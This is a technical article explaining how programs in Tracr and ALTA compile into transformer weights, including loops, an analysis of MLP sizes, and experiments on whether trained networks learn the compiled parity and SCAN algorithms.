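Tracr has no block for functions of three or more variables, so Lindner and colleagues build them by nesting functions of two variables. To add three digits $x$, $y$ and $z$, one MLP adds $x$ and $y$, and a later one adds $z$ to the result. The first MLP's lookup table needs 10 × 10 = 100 hidden units. The sum $x + y$ has 19 possible values, so the second table needs 19 × 10 = 190 hidden units.

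This works well because the second MLP only needs the sum of $x$ and $y$, not the digits themselves. For an arbitrary function of three digits, the first MLP has to pass on the pair $(x, y)$, which has 100 possible values, and the second then needs 1,000 hidden units. In general, if a function of $N$ variables with $K$ values each has no such shortcut, the last table needs

$$K^{N-1} \times K = K^N$$

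hidden units, as many as a single table over all the variables would. The residual stream also needs $K^{N-1}$ dimensions for the combination of the first $N - 1$ variables. For six digits, that makes a million hidden units and 100,000 dimensions.

When one single-input function follows another, Tracr merges them, which removes the intermediate result. For `3 * indices + 1` and a maximum length of 5, one table maps the indices 0 to 4 directly to 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13. Without merging, the intermediate values 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 would take up five more dimensions of the residual stream.

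### Transition rules

Shaw and colleagues wanted to avoid the growth of tables with the number of variables, so an ALTA program describes its MLP as a set of transition rules. Each rule has a list of conditions and changes one variable if all of them hold. The parity program, which passes a running result from each bit to its right-hand neighbour, contains this rule:

$$\texttt{parity} \leftarrow 1 \quad\text{if}\quad \texttt{parity} = 0,\ \texttt{parity\_left} = 1,\ \texttt{done} = 0,\ \texttt{done\_left} = 1$$

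In words, if the left neighbour has finished with parity 1, and the current position has not finished and holds a 0, the current position's new parity is 1.

Each rule becomes one hidden unit. Its column in the first matrix has a 1 for each condition, in the dimension of the required value, and zeros elsewhere. If the rule has $n$ conditions, the unit's bias, a constant that it adds to the sum, is $1 - n$:

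$$h = \mathrm{clip}\left(\sum_{c=1}^{n} x_c + 1 - n\right)$$

Here $x_c$ is the dimension that is 1 when condition $c$ holds, and clip is a ReLU that also caps its output at 1. If all $n$ conditions hold, the sum is $n$ and the unit outputs 1. If any condition fails, the input to clip is 0 or negative, so the unit outputs 0.

Tracr's unit for a pair of values, $\mathrm{relu}(x_i + y_j - 1)$, is the same construction with two conditions. However, Tracr makes one for every pair, while an ALTA rule can have any number of conditions and omit irrelevant variables.

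The rule's row in the second matrix contains the −1 and +1 that replace the variable's old value with the new one. At most one rule per variable may apply at a time. If two rules changed `parity` from 0 to 1, the stream's two `parity` dimensions would contain −1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1.

### The parity program's MLP

Seven rules are enough for the whole MLP of the parity program. Two change `parity`, one changes `done`, and four clear the variables that the attention heads write to. Suppose the current bit is 0, its position has not finished, and the left neighbour has finished with parity 1. The hidden units are then:

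| Conditions | Change | Sum + bias | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `parity` = 0, `parity_left` = 1, `done` = 0, `done_left` = 1 | `parity`: 0 to 1 | 4 − 3 | 1 |
| `parity` = 1, `parity_left` = 1, `done` = 0, `done_left` = 1 | `parity`: 1 to 0 | 3 − 3 | 0 |
| `done` = 0, `done_left` = 1 | `done`: 0 to 1 | 2 − 1 | 1 |
| `parity_left` = 0 | clear `parity_left` | 0 + 0 | 0 |
| `parity_left` = 1 | clear `parity_left` | 1 + 0 | 1 |
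| `done_left` = 0 | clear `done_left` | 0 + 0 | 0 |
| `done_left` = 1 | clear `done_left` | 1 + 0 | 1 |

Four units are active, and the second matrix adds up their changes. Each pair of numbers below gives the dimensions for the values 0 and 1:

| | `parity` | `parity_left` | `done` | `done_left` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the MLP | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| MLP output | −1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, −1 |
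| Sum | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The position now has parity 1 and has finished, and the two variables from its neighbour are empty.

All the rules read the vector as it was before the MLP. The first rule requires `done` to be 0, and it still applies even though another rule sets `done` to 1 in the same step. A rule that needs another rule's result can only use it in the next layer.

### Why few combinations need a hidden unit

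The parity program has no rule for a left neighbour with parity 0, because the current parity then stays the same. When no rule applies to a variable, the residual connection keeps its old value. A Tracr table writes its result to new dimensions, so it needs an entry for every input, even where the function returns the input unchanged.

A rule that omits some variables covers every combination of their values. The rule for `done` omits `parity` and `parity_left`, so it applies to four combinations of the four yes-or-no variables. It also omits the two index variables, so the number of rules does not grow with the length of the string.

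Shaw and colleagues give the example of checking whether a string of $N$ letters is in a list of $V$ words. With an alphabet of $K$ letters, a direct table needs $K^N$ hidden units. An ALTA program can start with the answer "no" and use one rule for each word to change it to "yes", which takes $V$ hidden units. With a 26-letter alphabet, a list of 1,000 five-letter words takes 1,000 units instead of 11,881,376.

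The ALTA paper reports its largest reduction in MLP size for SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The ALTA program for SCAN parses the command step by step. The program's variables have more than $10^{60}$ possible combinations of values, but the compiled MLP has fewer than 2,000 hidden units.

Some functions offer almost no saving. Suppose a single MLP had to compute the parity of 20 bits, each stored in its own variable at the same position. Changing any one bit changes the answer, so no rule could leave a bit out, and every string with an odd number of ones would need its own rule:

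| Function | Units in a table of all combinations | Units with rules |
|---|---|---|
| One step of the parity program, without the indices | 16 | 7 |
| Parity of 20 bits in a single MLP | 1,048,576 | 524,288 |
| Five-letter word in a list of 1,000 | 11,881,376 | 1,000 |
| One step of the SCAN program | more than $10^{60}$ | fewer than 2,000 |

The parity program avoids the problem by combining only two bits at a time. The saving therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the compiler. A programmer has to break the task into steps that each change a few variables and depend on a few others.

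### Rules from a Python function

A programmer can write the MLP as a list of rules or as an ordinary Python function. For the parity program, Shaw and colleagues give a function with a single `if` statement. The function is shorter and easier to read than a list of rules, and the compiler can find the rules by running it on every possible combination of values.

This loses much of the saving, because one run of the function shows only the result for one combination of values, not which variables mattered. If each rule came from a single combination and listed the value of every variable, the rules in the parity program for strings of up to 20 bits would also have conditions on the two index variables, which have 400 combinations. The program would need 800 rules for `parity` and 1,600 for `done`, plus the four that clear variables, whereas the same MLP written by hand has seven rules.

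Even finding the rules this way is infeasible for the SCAN program, because a computer that tried a billion combinations per second would need more than $10^{43}$ years. Shaw and colleagues let programmers write the rules directly in such cases, or when they want more control over the result.

### Extra layers for numbers and sets

The conditions of a rule need one-hot vectors, but ALTA also has numerical and set variables. Shaw and colleagues therefore compile an MLP with four layers of weights instead of the usual two. The first two layers turn numerical and set variables into one-hot vectors, and the last two apply the rules. A program that has only categorical variables could omit the first two.

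Clipping makes converting numbers to buckets simpler than in Tracr, because one clipped unit can form a step that would otherwise require two ordinary ReLUs. Suppose the buckets are the whole numbers from 0 to 5 and the input is 2.8. One layer can compare the input with the thresholds 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, which gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The next layer can subtract each step from the one before it. Only the difference between the steps at 2.5 and 3.5 is 1, so the number belongs in bucket 3.

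For a set variable, a hidden unit can recognise one particular set. To recognise {1, 4}, the unit can have a weight of 1 on the dimensions for 1 and 4, a weight of −1 on all other dimensions, and a bias of −1. The set {1, 4} then produces 2 − 1 = 1. The negative weights are necessary to exclude larger sets such as {1, 4, 5}, which produces 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

### When rules are still expensive

Even with rules, arithmetic on large categorical variables requires a large MLP, because almost every combination of inputs changes the result. For example, the MLP in ALTA's interpreter for the subtraction-based language SUBLEQ grows with $N^3$ for $N$ possible memory values. With one byte per cell, $N$ is 256 and $N^3$ is about 16.8 million.

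Subtraction has two inputs, which accounts for a factor of $N^2$. The remaining factor of $N$ presumably arises because every rule must include the old value of the variable it changes as a condition. If the difference goes into a third variable, each pair of inputs needs up to $N$ rules, one for each old value. Tracr writes the difference to new dimensions and would need $N^2$ hidden units, or 65,536 for a byte. Converting the inputs to numbers and sorting their difference into buckets would take only about a thousand hidden units.

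## How ALTA compiles loops

An ALTA program's transition rules describe one small step, such as combining a bit with the parity of the bits to its left. Computing the parity of a long string takes many such steps, and the number depends on the input. RASP has no loops, so Tracr cannot compile such a program directly.

### Why a Tracr network has a fixed depth

Tracr gives each operation in a program its own place in the transformer's stack of layers. The lines of a RASP program each run once, in order. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) uses a variant called RASP-L, in which each line compiles to at most one layer. The program therefore fixes the number of layers before the transformer receives any input.

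A programmer can unroll a loop by writing out its body once for every repetition. For strings of up to 20 bits, a sequential parity program in RASP would contain 19 copies of the lines that fetch the left neighbour's result and combine it with the current bit. Tracr would put each copy in a separate layer, and the layers would differ only in which rows and columns they use. For 21 bits, the programmer would have to add another copy and recompile.

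### One layer as the body of a loop

ALTA's compiler produces the weights of a single layer, and the network applies that layer repeatedly. This is weight sharing. If $x^{(k)}$ is the residual stream after $k$ passes, the next pass computes

$$x' = x^{(k)} + \mathrm{Attn}(x^{(k)}), \qquad x^{(k+1)} = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x')$$

where the weights of Attn and MLP do not depend on $k$. As ordinary code, the network is a loop:

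```
x = embed(input)
while not finished(x):
    x = x + attention(x)
    x = x + mlp(x)
```

The residual stream contains the current values of all the program's variables, and this is the only state that carries over from one pass to the next. In Tracr, an operation's place in the stack of layers determines when it runs. ALTA instead includes every rule in every pass, so a program with several phases needs a variable that records the current phase and rules with conditions on that variable.

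Researchers call a transformer with shared weights a Universal Transformer if its number of layers can depend on the input. To end the loop, an ALTA program specifies a variable and the value that marks a position as finished. In the parity program, this is `done` = 1. The user can also set a maximum number of layers. Shaw and colleagues define the halting condition for each position separately, and the loop presumably ends when every position meets it.

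Once a position in the parity program is finished, extra passes through the layer don't change its result, because every rule that changes `parity` or `done` requires `done` to be 0. The addition program likewise has a final phase in which nothing changes. A standard transformer with a fixed number of layers can therefore also run these programs, provided that every layer has the compiled weights and there are enough layers for the longest input.

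### Why attention outputs return to null

ALTA's heads write to the same dimensions in every pass, so the compiler's clearing rules reset the heads' outputs to null at the end of each pass.

The string [1, 1, 0] shows what would go wrong without these rules. In the first pass, the third position reads its left neighbour's original bit, so its `parity_left` is (0, 1), the code for 1. The neighbour has not finished yet, so the third position does nothing. Meanwhile the neighbour combines its own 1 with the 1 at the first position and gets parity 0. In the second pass, the head adds the code for this 0 to the old value:

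$$(0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1)$$

The vector now meets both conditions, `parity_left` = 0 and `parity_left` = 1. This triggers the rule that flips the current parity when `parity_left` is 1, and the last position ends with parity 1. The correct answer is 0, because the string contains two ones.

So a value that a head fetches lasts only until the end of the pass. If the program needs it later, a rule has to copy it into an ordinary variable.

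### The parity of [1, 0, 1]

At the start, each position's `parity` is its own bit, and only the first position has `done` = 1. Two heads fetch the left neighbour's values. The first position has no left neighbour and reads its own values instead. The table gives each variable at the three positions, with a dash for null:

| After | `parity` | `done` | `parity_left` | `done_left` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
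| embedding | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | –, –, – | –, –, – |
| attention, pass 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| MLP, pass 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | –, –, – | –, –, – |
| attention, pass 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| MLP, pass 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | –, –, – | –, –, – |

In the first pass, the middle position's neighbour has already finished with parity 1. The middle position combines this with its own 0, gets 1, and sets its `done` flag. The last position doesn't update yet because its neighbour is still unfinished. In the second pass, the last position combines its own 1 with the middle position's parity of 1 and gets 0. All three flags are now 1, so the loop ends. The output, [1, 1, 0], gives the parity of the string up to each position, so the last entry is the parity of the whole string.

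A string of $N$ bits takes $N - 1$ passes. In each pass, the layer updates all $N$ positions, but only one update advances the calculation. For 20 bits, the network makes 19 × 20 = 380 updates, of which 19 advance the calculation.

### Absolute and relative positions

The program in the table finds the left neighbour by absolute position, so it needs index variables and a maximum length. The version with relative positions needs neither, because its heads always read from the position immediately to the left.

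This version puts a START token before the string, with `parity` = 0 and `done` = 1. On START, 1, 0, 1, the `parity` variable develops as follows:

| | START | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pass 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pass 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first pass changes only a `done` flag, because combining the first bit with START's 0 leaves the bit unchanged. So the relative version takes three passes, while the absolute version takes two. Shaw and colleagues give $N - 1$ layers for both, which is right for the relative version if $N$ includes the START token.

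START has no left neighbour, so its heads select nothing and average over the whole sequence. These averages are harmless. START is already finished, so no rule uses them to change its parity. The clearing rules also remove them, because a rule with a single condition subtracts exactly the value present, even if it is a fraction.

### Programs with more state

The loop lets ALTA express much longer calculations with a modest number of rules. Shaw and colleagues report these sizes:

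| Program | Transition rules | Heads | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, sequential | 7 | 2 | $N - 1$ |
| Parity, Sum + Modulo, up to 20 ones | 31 | 1 | 1 |
| Addition of numbers with up to $N$ digits | 884 | 6 | $N + 2$ |
| SCAN | fewer than 2,000 | 13 | up to 512 |
| SUBLEQ interpreter, $N$ possible memory values | proportional to $N^3$ | 5 | 3 per instruction |

The addition program works like addition on paper. For 34 + 56, the input is START, 3, 4, +, 5, 6, END, and the answer appears at the positions of the second number. Three pointers, each a binary variable that is 1 at a single position, mark the two digits to add and the place for the result. A head fetches a digit by attending to the position where the pointer is 1. To move a pointer one place to the left, every position copies the pointer value of its right neighbour, so the program needs no absolute positions.

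In its first digit step, the program adds 4 and 6, writes 0 and sets the carry to 1. In the next step, it adds 3, 5 and the carry, and writes 9. When the pointer in the first number reaches START, the program writes the last carry and stops. All positions fetch the same two digits and calculate the same carry, so the carry is a global variable with one copy at each position. Only the position with the output pointer writes a digit.

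Shaw and colleagues tested the compiled network on pairs of numbers with 1 to 50 digits, and every answer was correct. Their formula gives 52 layers for a 50-digit addition, and all the layers have the same weights.

The SCAN program first parses a command and then translates it into actions. It uses a shift-reduce parser, which keeps a stack of words and phrases. "Shift" moves the next word onto the stack, and "reduce" replaces the top of the stack with a phrase according to a grammar rule. For "jump twice", with NT standing for a phrase, the steps are:

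| Action | Stack | Rules in the parse tree | Remaining input |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | empty | none | jump, twice |
| shift | jump | none | twice |
| reduce | NT | NT → jump | twice |
| shift | NT, twice | NT → jump | empty |
| reduce | NT | NT → jump, NT → NT twice | empty |

The stack and the tree grow during parsing, but the residual stream at one position has a fixed width, so the program spreads them over many positions. It adds "memory" tokens to the input, stores one item at each, and uses pointers to track the top of the stack and the next free place in the tree. In each pass, attention heads fetch the top three stack symbols and the next word, and the MLP performs one shift or reduce. Once the tree is complete, the program goes through it and writes the actions.

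The program and the compiled network both solve every example in the SCAN dataset. The longest examples need up to 512 layers, though Shaw and colleagues think a program with fewer layers probably exists.

### Compiling an interpreter

The weights of the parity, addition and SCAN networks contain the program, so each network does one task. The SUBLEQ network's weights contain an interpreter, and the program is part of the input, so the user can run a different program by changing only the input tokens.

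SUBLEQ's single instruction takes three addresses, $a$, $b$ and $c$. It subtracts the value at $a$ from the value at $b$ and may then jump to $c$. This instruction is enough to write any program, given unlimited memory. In the ALTA version, each token is one memory cell, and the final values of the cells are the output.

The program takes three passes for each instruction. In the first, it reads the three addresses and stops if $a$ or $b$ is negative. In the second, it subtracts, writes the result to cell $b$ and records whether to jump. In the third, it moves on to the next instruction or to the one at $c$. The second pass needs the addresses read in the first. The printed listing uses them directly as queries after a head has fetched them, but the clearing rules would have removed them by then. The version that Shaw and colleagues tested therefore presumably copies them first.

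*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput et al., 2023) directly specifies the matrices of a SUBLEQ interpreter. The interpreter's loop body is a stack of nine different layers, and each pass through it executes one instruction. ALTA instead runs the same layer three times.

The difference comes mostly from how the two designs store numbers. Giannou and colleagues write each number in binary, with −1 and 1 as the digits. To subtract, the network flips the bits of one number, adds 1, and adds the result to the other number. Each operation takes a feed-forward step. ALTA looks up the difference in one step, which uses fewer layers but needs the much larger MLP.

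Their design also handles errors and halting differently. Softmax attention never copies a value perfectly, and small errors can build up from one instruction to the next in a loop, so the last of the nine layers restores each bit to exactly −1 or 1. Every program ends with an instruction that subtracts 0 and jumps to itself, so the state stops changing even if the loop continues, and the network has no halting variable.

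*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) extends this approach from one instruction to 22 and reduces the number of layers to eight. The layers fetch the instruction, read its operands, follow pointers, subtract, write the result, test the jump condition, choose the next instruction and correct errors. Adding instructions does not add layers, because all 22 use the same subtraction. For example, the network adds 1 to a number by subtracting −1 and copies a number by subtracting 0. The subtraction takes one layer, with six hidden units for each bit of the result. The loop ends when the program counter, which contains the address of the next instruction, reaches 0.

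Loom's entire state is a table of 155 rows and 1,024 columns, with room for 928 instructions and 64 memory cells of 8 bits each. Its 4.7 million weights, 99.9% of which are zero, are the same for every program. A separate compiler translates a subset of the programming language C into Loom's instructions. Turkcan ran the game Snake on Loom, as well as a 284-instruction Sudoku solver that used a configuration with more memory cells, and the network passed all 111 of his tests. Loom is slow, though. One move in Snake takes about 84 instructions at about 10 milliseconds each on a desktop graphics card, or about 0.8 seconds in total.

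For interpretability research, an interpreter such as Loom is a different kind of test case from the compiled parity program. Understanding Loom's weights perfectly would show how it executes instructions, but a researcher would have to read its state to tell whether it is solving a Sudoku or playing Snake.

Which of the two approaches a compiled network follows can depend on the program. Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, compiles a Turing machine's rule table into weights, and each forward pass executes one step of the machine. For most machines, the resulting network does one task, but compiling a universal Turing machine, which can simulate any other from a description on its tape, would produce an interpreter. Bates's transformer also stores its state differently from Loom. It adds a vector to a history after every step and finds the current content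 of a tape cell by searching the history for the last step that wrote to it. Its memory use therefore grows with running time, while Loom's stays constant.

### Loops through output tokens

A language model already runs in a loop when it generates text, because each new token requires another run of the same network. Zhou and colleagues point out that this "outer-loop" makes up for RASP's lack of loops. The text then stores the program's state, and each run of the network only has to carry out one step.

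The parity format puts a letter before each bit to mark its position. For [1, 0, 1], the prompt is "a 1 b 0 c 1 >", and the network continues with "+ a − c +". A plus sign means the number of ones so far is even, and a minus sign means it is odd. After each sign, the network finds the next 1 in the prompt, writes its letter, and then writes the opposite sign. The final plus sign is the answer.

Shaw and colleagues argue that computing with intermediate tokens can be inefficient. Choosing a token is also a discrete decision, so gradients cannot flow through it, and training usually needs examples of the intermediate steps. ALTA's loop avoids blocking gradients in this way because it carries the whole residual stream into the next pass.

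On parity, however, ALTA's sequential program does much more work than the text format for long strings. It runs the layer on all $N$ positions about $N$ times, making about $N^2$ updates. The text format needs at most $2N + 1$ output tokens and about as many prompt tokens, each of which goes through a fixed number of layers once. Its intermediate results are also readable as text, whereas reading ALTA's requires decoding the residual stream after each pass.

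In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) simulate a Turing machine with a transformer that writes one token for each step, recording the new state, the symbol written and the direction of movement. At regular intervals, the transformer also writes the machine's position on the tape in binary. To read a tape cell, it finds the last token that records a write to that cell, determining one binary digit of that token's position in each layer. The number of layers therefore grows with the logarithm of the running time.

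Before rounding errors, the values in this residual stream are only −1, 0 and 1, so the construction works in the low-precision number formats of real language models. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens. In a second version, the network occasionally writes a summary of the tape and continues from the summary alone, so the context length depends on how much tape the machine uses rather than how long it runs.

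Turing machines are poorly suited to practical algorithms because they move along the tape one cell at a time. In *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) use a transformer to simulate a computer that can access any memory cell directly. Whenever the program writes to memory, the network outputs the address and the value in binary. To read a cell, an attention head finds the most recent entry with that address. For $t$ instructions on numbers of $w$ bits, the number of tokens is proportional to $t w^2$, or to $t w$ if the program does not multiply or divide. Simulating the program through a Turing machine can take a number of tokens proportional to $t^2$.

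### The cost in depth

In ALTA, each sequential step requires another pass through the layer, and each pass must wait for the previous one to end. The sequential program takes 999 passes to compute the parity of 1,000 bits. Shaw and colleagues' Sum + Modulo program takes one pass, but it needs more rules for each additional 1 in the string.

Parity can be computed with fewer layers than this. Brösamle and Eckstein show that a transformer can recognise any regular language, a class of simple patterns that includes parity, with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The network combines neighbouring symbols into pairs, pairs into groups of four, and so on, so ten doublings are enough for 1,000 bits.

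An ALTA program could use the same idea. Each position would start with a pointer to its left neighbour. In every pass, it would combine its parity with the parity at the pointer, even if that position had not finished, and then replace its pointer with the one stored there. The pointer's distance would double each time, so 1,000 bits would take 10 passes. But the program would need absolute positions and many more rules, because each rule that changes a pointer has to specify the old and new index. The 999 passes therefore result from the chosen algorithm and its small set of rules.

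### No layer normalisation

Like Tracr, ALTA omits layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Shaw and colleagues leave it out to simplify compilation.

In the relative parity program, for example, four variables take up eight dimensions. Before attention, only `parity` and `done` have values, so two of the eight entries are 1. After attention, all four variables have values, so four entries are 1. If the network normalised these entries, a stored 1 would become 1.73 before attention but 1 before the MLP, and a stored 0 would become −0.58 and then −1. The rules' conditions rely on these values always being 1 and 0.

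In this program a compiler could correct for the change, because the number of ones at each point is almost always the same. Correcting for it would be harder with set variables, whose number of ones varies, or with numerical variables, whose size would affect how every other variable at the position appears. Brösamle and Eckstein also omit normalisation, but they note that their constructions could be modified to work with it.

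## Whether training finds the compiled algorithm

A compiled network proves that weights implementing an algorithm exist, but not that gradient descent would find them, or any others with the same behaviour. ALTA's 7-rule parity program works for strings of any length, but every transformer that Shaw and colleagues trained on parity in the ordinary way failed on strings with more ones than it had seen in training.

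Training can miss an algorithm for two reasons. A different program may give the same answers on all the training examples, so the examples don't determine which one is learned. Or the search may end at a different solution even though the algorithm fits the examples perfectly.

### Minimal programs

One rule of the sequential parity program changes `parity` from 1 to 0 when the left neighbour has finished with parity 1. This happens only at the second 1 in a string, the fourth, and so on. If no training string contains more than one 1, the rule never applies during training. Deleting it would not change any answer on the training set, but the shortened program would return 1 instead of 0 for "11".

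Shaw and colleagues define this formally. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the set of MLP inputs that occur when the program runs on the training strings, across all positions and layers. A rule set is minimal with respect to $\mathcal{D}$ if deleting any rule, or any condition of a rule, would change the MLP's output on at least one input in $\mathcal{D}$.

The definition gives a test that needs no training, which is to reduce the program to its minimal version for the training set and check whether that version still solves the test set. In practice, Shaw and colleagues delete the rules that never apply on the training set and give default values to tokens and positions that never occur in it. They assume that the remaining rules have no unnecessary conditions.

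For training strings of up to 20 bits, the three parity programs come out differently:

| Program | What the minimal version lacks | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential, absolute positions | embeddings for positions beyond the 20th | longer strings |
| Sum + Modulo | rules for more than 20 ones | strings with more than 20 ones |
| Sequential, relative positions | nothing it needs | nowhere |

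The addition program does even better on this test, because its minimal version for numbers of at most three digits can add numbers of any length.

### Two theorems about the compiled weights

The theorems concern an MLP that learns to reproduce the program's intermediate values. If $z^n$ is the $n$-th input in $\mathcal{D}$ and $\hat\theta$ stands for the compiled weights, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_n \lVert f(\theta, z^n) - f(\hat\theta, z^n) \rVert_1 + \alpha \lVert \theta \rVert_1, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

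The first term measures how far the MLP's outputs are from the program's. The second is a regulariser proportional to the sum of the absolute values of all weights and biases. A point is a strict coordinate-wise local optimum if slightly changing any single weight, with the others fixed, increases the loss. According to the two theorems, the compiled weights are such a point if and only if the rule set is minimal with respect to $\mathcal{D}$.

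Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and one entry of the second matrix falls from 1 to 0.99. The penalty falls by 0.005. If the rule applies to at least one training input, the output there is wrong by 0.01, so the loss rises. If it applies to none, its hidden unit is always 0, the error stays the same, and the loss falls. The penalty therefore pulls the weights of an unused rule towards zero.

The argument for the biases uses the other half of the definition. In a minimal rule set, each rule has an input that meets all its conditions and, for each condition, an input that fails only that one. Lowering the bias weakens the hidden unit's activation on the first input, and raising it partly activates the unit on the other inputs.

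The proof that a non-minimal rule set never gives a strict coordinate-wise optimum has a gap. Suppose a rule changes $x$ from 0 to 1 if $x = 0$, $y = 1$ and $w = 1$, and $w$ is 1 on every training input. The condition on $w$ is then superfluous, and Shaw and colleagues write that its weight does not affect the error. But lowering this weight to 0.99 lowers the hidden unit to 0.99 whenever the rule applies. Because the rule changes two dimensions, the error grows by 0.02, while the penalty falls by only 0.005. The compiled weights can therefore still be a strict coordinate-wise optimum. Only a joint change improves the loss. Lowering the weight and raising the bias by the same amount leaves every training output unchanged and reduces the penalty. The theorem does hold for rules that never apply, which is the only case the experiments use.

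Even with this repaired, the theorems fall well short of showing that training will find the program. They cover only the MLP and only categorical variables, and they assume that the network trains on the program's intermediate values, with the embeddings and attention heads already correct. They also consider one weight at a time, whereas gradient descent changes all of them at once. The loss may have many other local optima, so a network that starts from random weights may never come near the compiled weights, as Shaw and colleagues acknowledge.

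### Training on intermediate values

Shaw and colleagues tested whether minimality predicts what networks learn by training on execution traces. They ran each parity program in ALTA's interpreter on the training strings and recorded all variables before and after every MLP. They then trained an MLP to turn each "before" vector into the matching "after" vector, adding a little random noise to the inputs so that it would tolerate small numerical errors. The compiler supplied all the other weights.

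The training strings had up to 20 bits and the test strings up to 40, with roughly equal numbers of examples for each count of ones. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Source of the traces | Up to 20 bits | More than 20 bits | More than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, relative | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sequential, absolute | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| Sum + Modulo | 100% | 78% | 50% |

Each network failed where the minimal version of its program fails. On Sum + Modulo, the network can handle long strings with few ones but does no better than chance on long strings with many ones, and the 78% is an average over both.

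The relative program's perfect score is not very surprising, because its MLP takes only four yes-or-no variables as input. Apart from the START token, every combination of these variables that occurs in a 40-bit string also occurs in very short ones, so the longer test strings give the MLP almost no new inputs. The absolute program follows the same procedure, but position 21 has an index that was never in the MLP's training inputs. It fails because of how it represents positions, and more training on the same strings would not fix this.

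### Training on inputs and outputs alone

Ordinary training provides only the strings and their correct outputs, and the network has to learn all its weights. Shaw and colleagues trained eight kinds of transformer on the same parity data, varying the number of layers, weight sharing and the position encoding. All eight reached 100% on strings of up to 20 bits. On the rest they scored:

| Positions | Layers | Shared weights | More than 20 bits | More than 20 ones |
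|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | 8 | no | 60% | 51% |
| Relative | 8 | yes | 65% | 52% |
| Relative | 40 | no | 55% | 51% |
| Relative | 40 | yes | 54% | 48% |
| Absolute | 8 | no | 49% | 50% |
| Absolute | 8 | yes | 50% | 52% |
| Absolute | 40 | no | 50% | 51% |
| Absolute | 40 | yes | 52% | 51% |

The fourth row matters most. Its network has relative positions, shared weights and 40 layers, which is enough to run the sequential program on every test string, but it scored 54%.

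The networks with relative positions did somewhat better than chance on long strings, but only because some long strings contain no more ones than the training strings did. Once strings had slightly more than 20 ones, the networks began to give the same answer to all of them. A network that always answers 1 is right when the number of ones is odd and wrong when it is even, so its accuracy is about 50%.

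### Few rules or few layers

The networks behaved like the minimal Sum + Modulo program, which has the fewest layers but needs 31 rules to handle up to 20 ones. The sequential program needs only 7 rules, so the networks should have behaved like it if training favoured programs with few rules. Shaw and colleagues therefore conclude that the number of ALTA rules does not measure the kind of simplicity that training favours here.

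The sequential program's count of 7 rules also depends on weight sharing. Without it, a network needs a separate copy of the rules in each layer, which makes 140 rules for a 20-bit string, and Sum + Modulo becomes the smaller program. That could explain the results for networks without weight sharing. But the networks with shared weights needed only one copy and still did not learn the sequential program.

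A plausible reason is that training can acquire the counting method piece by piece. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) points out that a transformer that mostly ignores its position embeddings essentially averages all its inputs in the first layer, and gives this as a reason to expect that some ordinary transformer can learn parity. Later parts of the network can recover the number of ones from this average and the input length. The network then needs to learn only a table with 21 entries, and each correct entry improves the score immediately. The sequential method gives less partial credit, since a single wrong step flips the final answer. Shaw and colleagues did not test this explanation.

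The comparison also covered only behaviour. A trained network that fails on inputs with more than 20 ones may not contain the compiled Sum + Modulo network's head that counts the ones and MLP that looks up the parity.

### More layers on SCAN

The result was the same on SCAN, a harder benchmark in which models translate commands into actions. Shaw and colleagues used its length split, which tests on longer examples than the training set contains, and three maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits, which test on unfamiliar combinations of familiar words. The minimal version of the ALTA program for each training set scores 100% on the corresponding test set, so the training data exercise every rule the test requires.

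To match the 512 layers that the compiled program can take, Shaw and colleagues trained transformers with as many as 256 encoder layers, which read the command, and 256 decoder layers, which write the actions. With shared weights and relative positions, the test accuracies for some of the depths were:

| Layers in encoder and in decoder | 2 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11% | 9% | 7% | 5% |
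| MCD1 | 5% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| MCD2 | 9% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| MCD3 | 12% | 6% | 7% | 3% |

No configuration exceeded 13% on any split. Without weight sharing, memory limited the networks to 64 layers on each side, and adding layers did not help there either.

Every network fitted its training set, including those with only two layers on each side, so a shallow solution to the training examples exists. Shaw and colleagues suspect that training is biased towards such solutions, even when the network has more layers available.

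### Parallel and sequential algorithms on graphs

Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, found a similar preference in a different architecture, the graph attention network, in which each node attends only to its neighbours. A transformer is the special case in which every position is connected to every other. They compiled two algorithms into these networks: breadth-first search, which explores a graph level by level, and Bellman-Ford, which finds shortest paths by updating many nodes at once. They also trained networks on these two algorithms and on depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before turning back.

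All three reached about 99% on graphs of the sizes in the training set. On larger graphs, the average accuracies were:

| Algorithm | Trained with traces | Trained without traces |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Bellman-Ford | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| Depth-first search | 11.8% | 16.5% |

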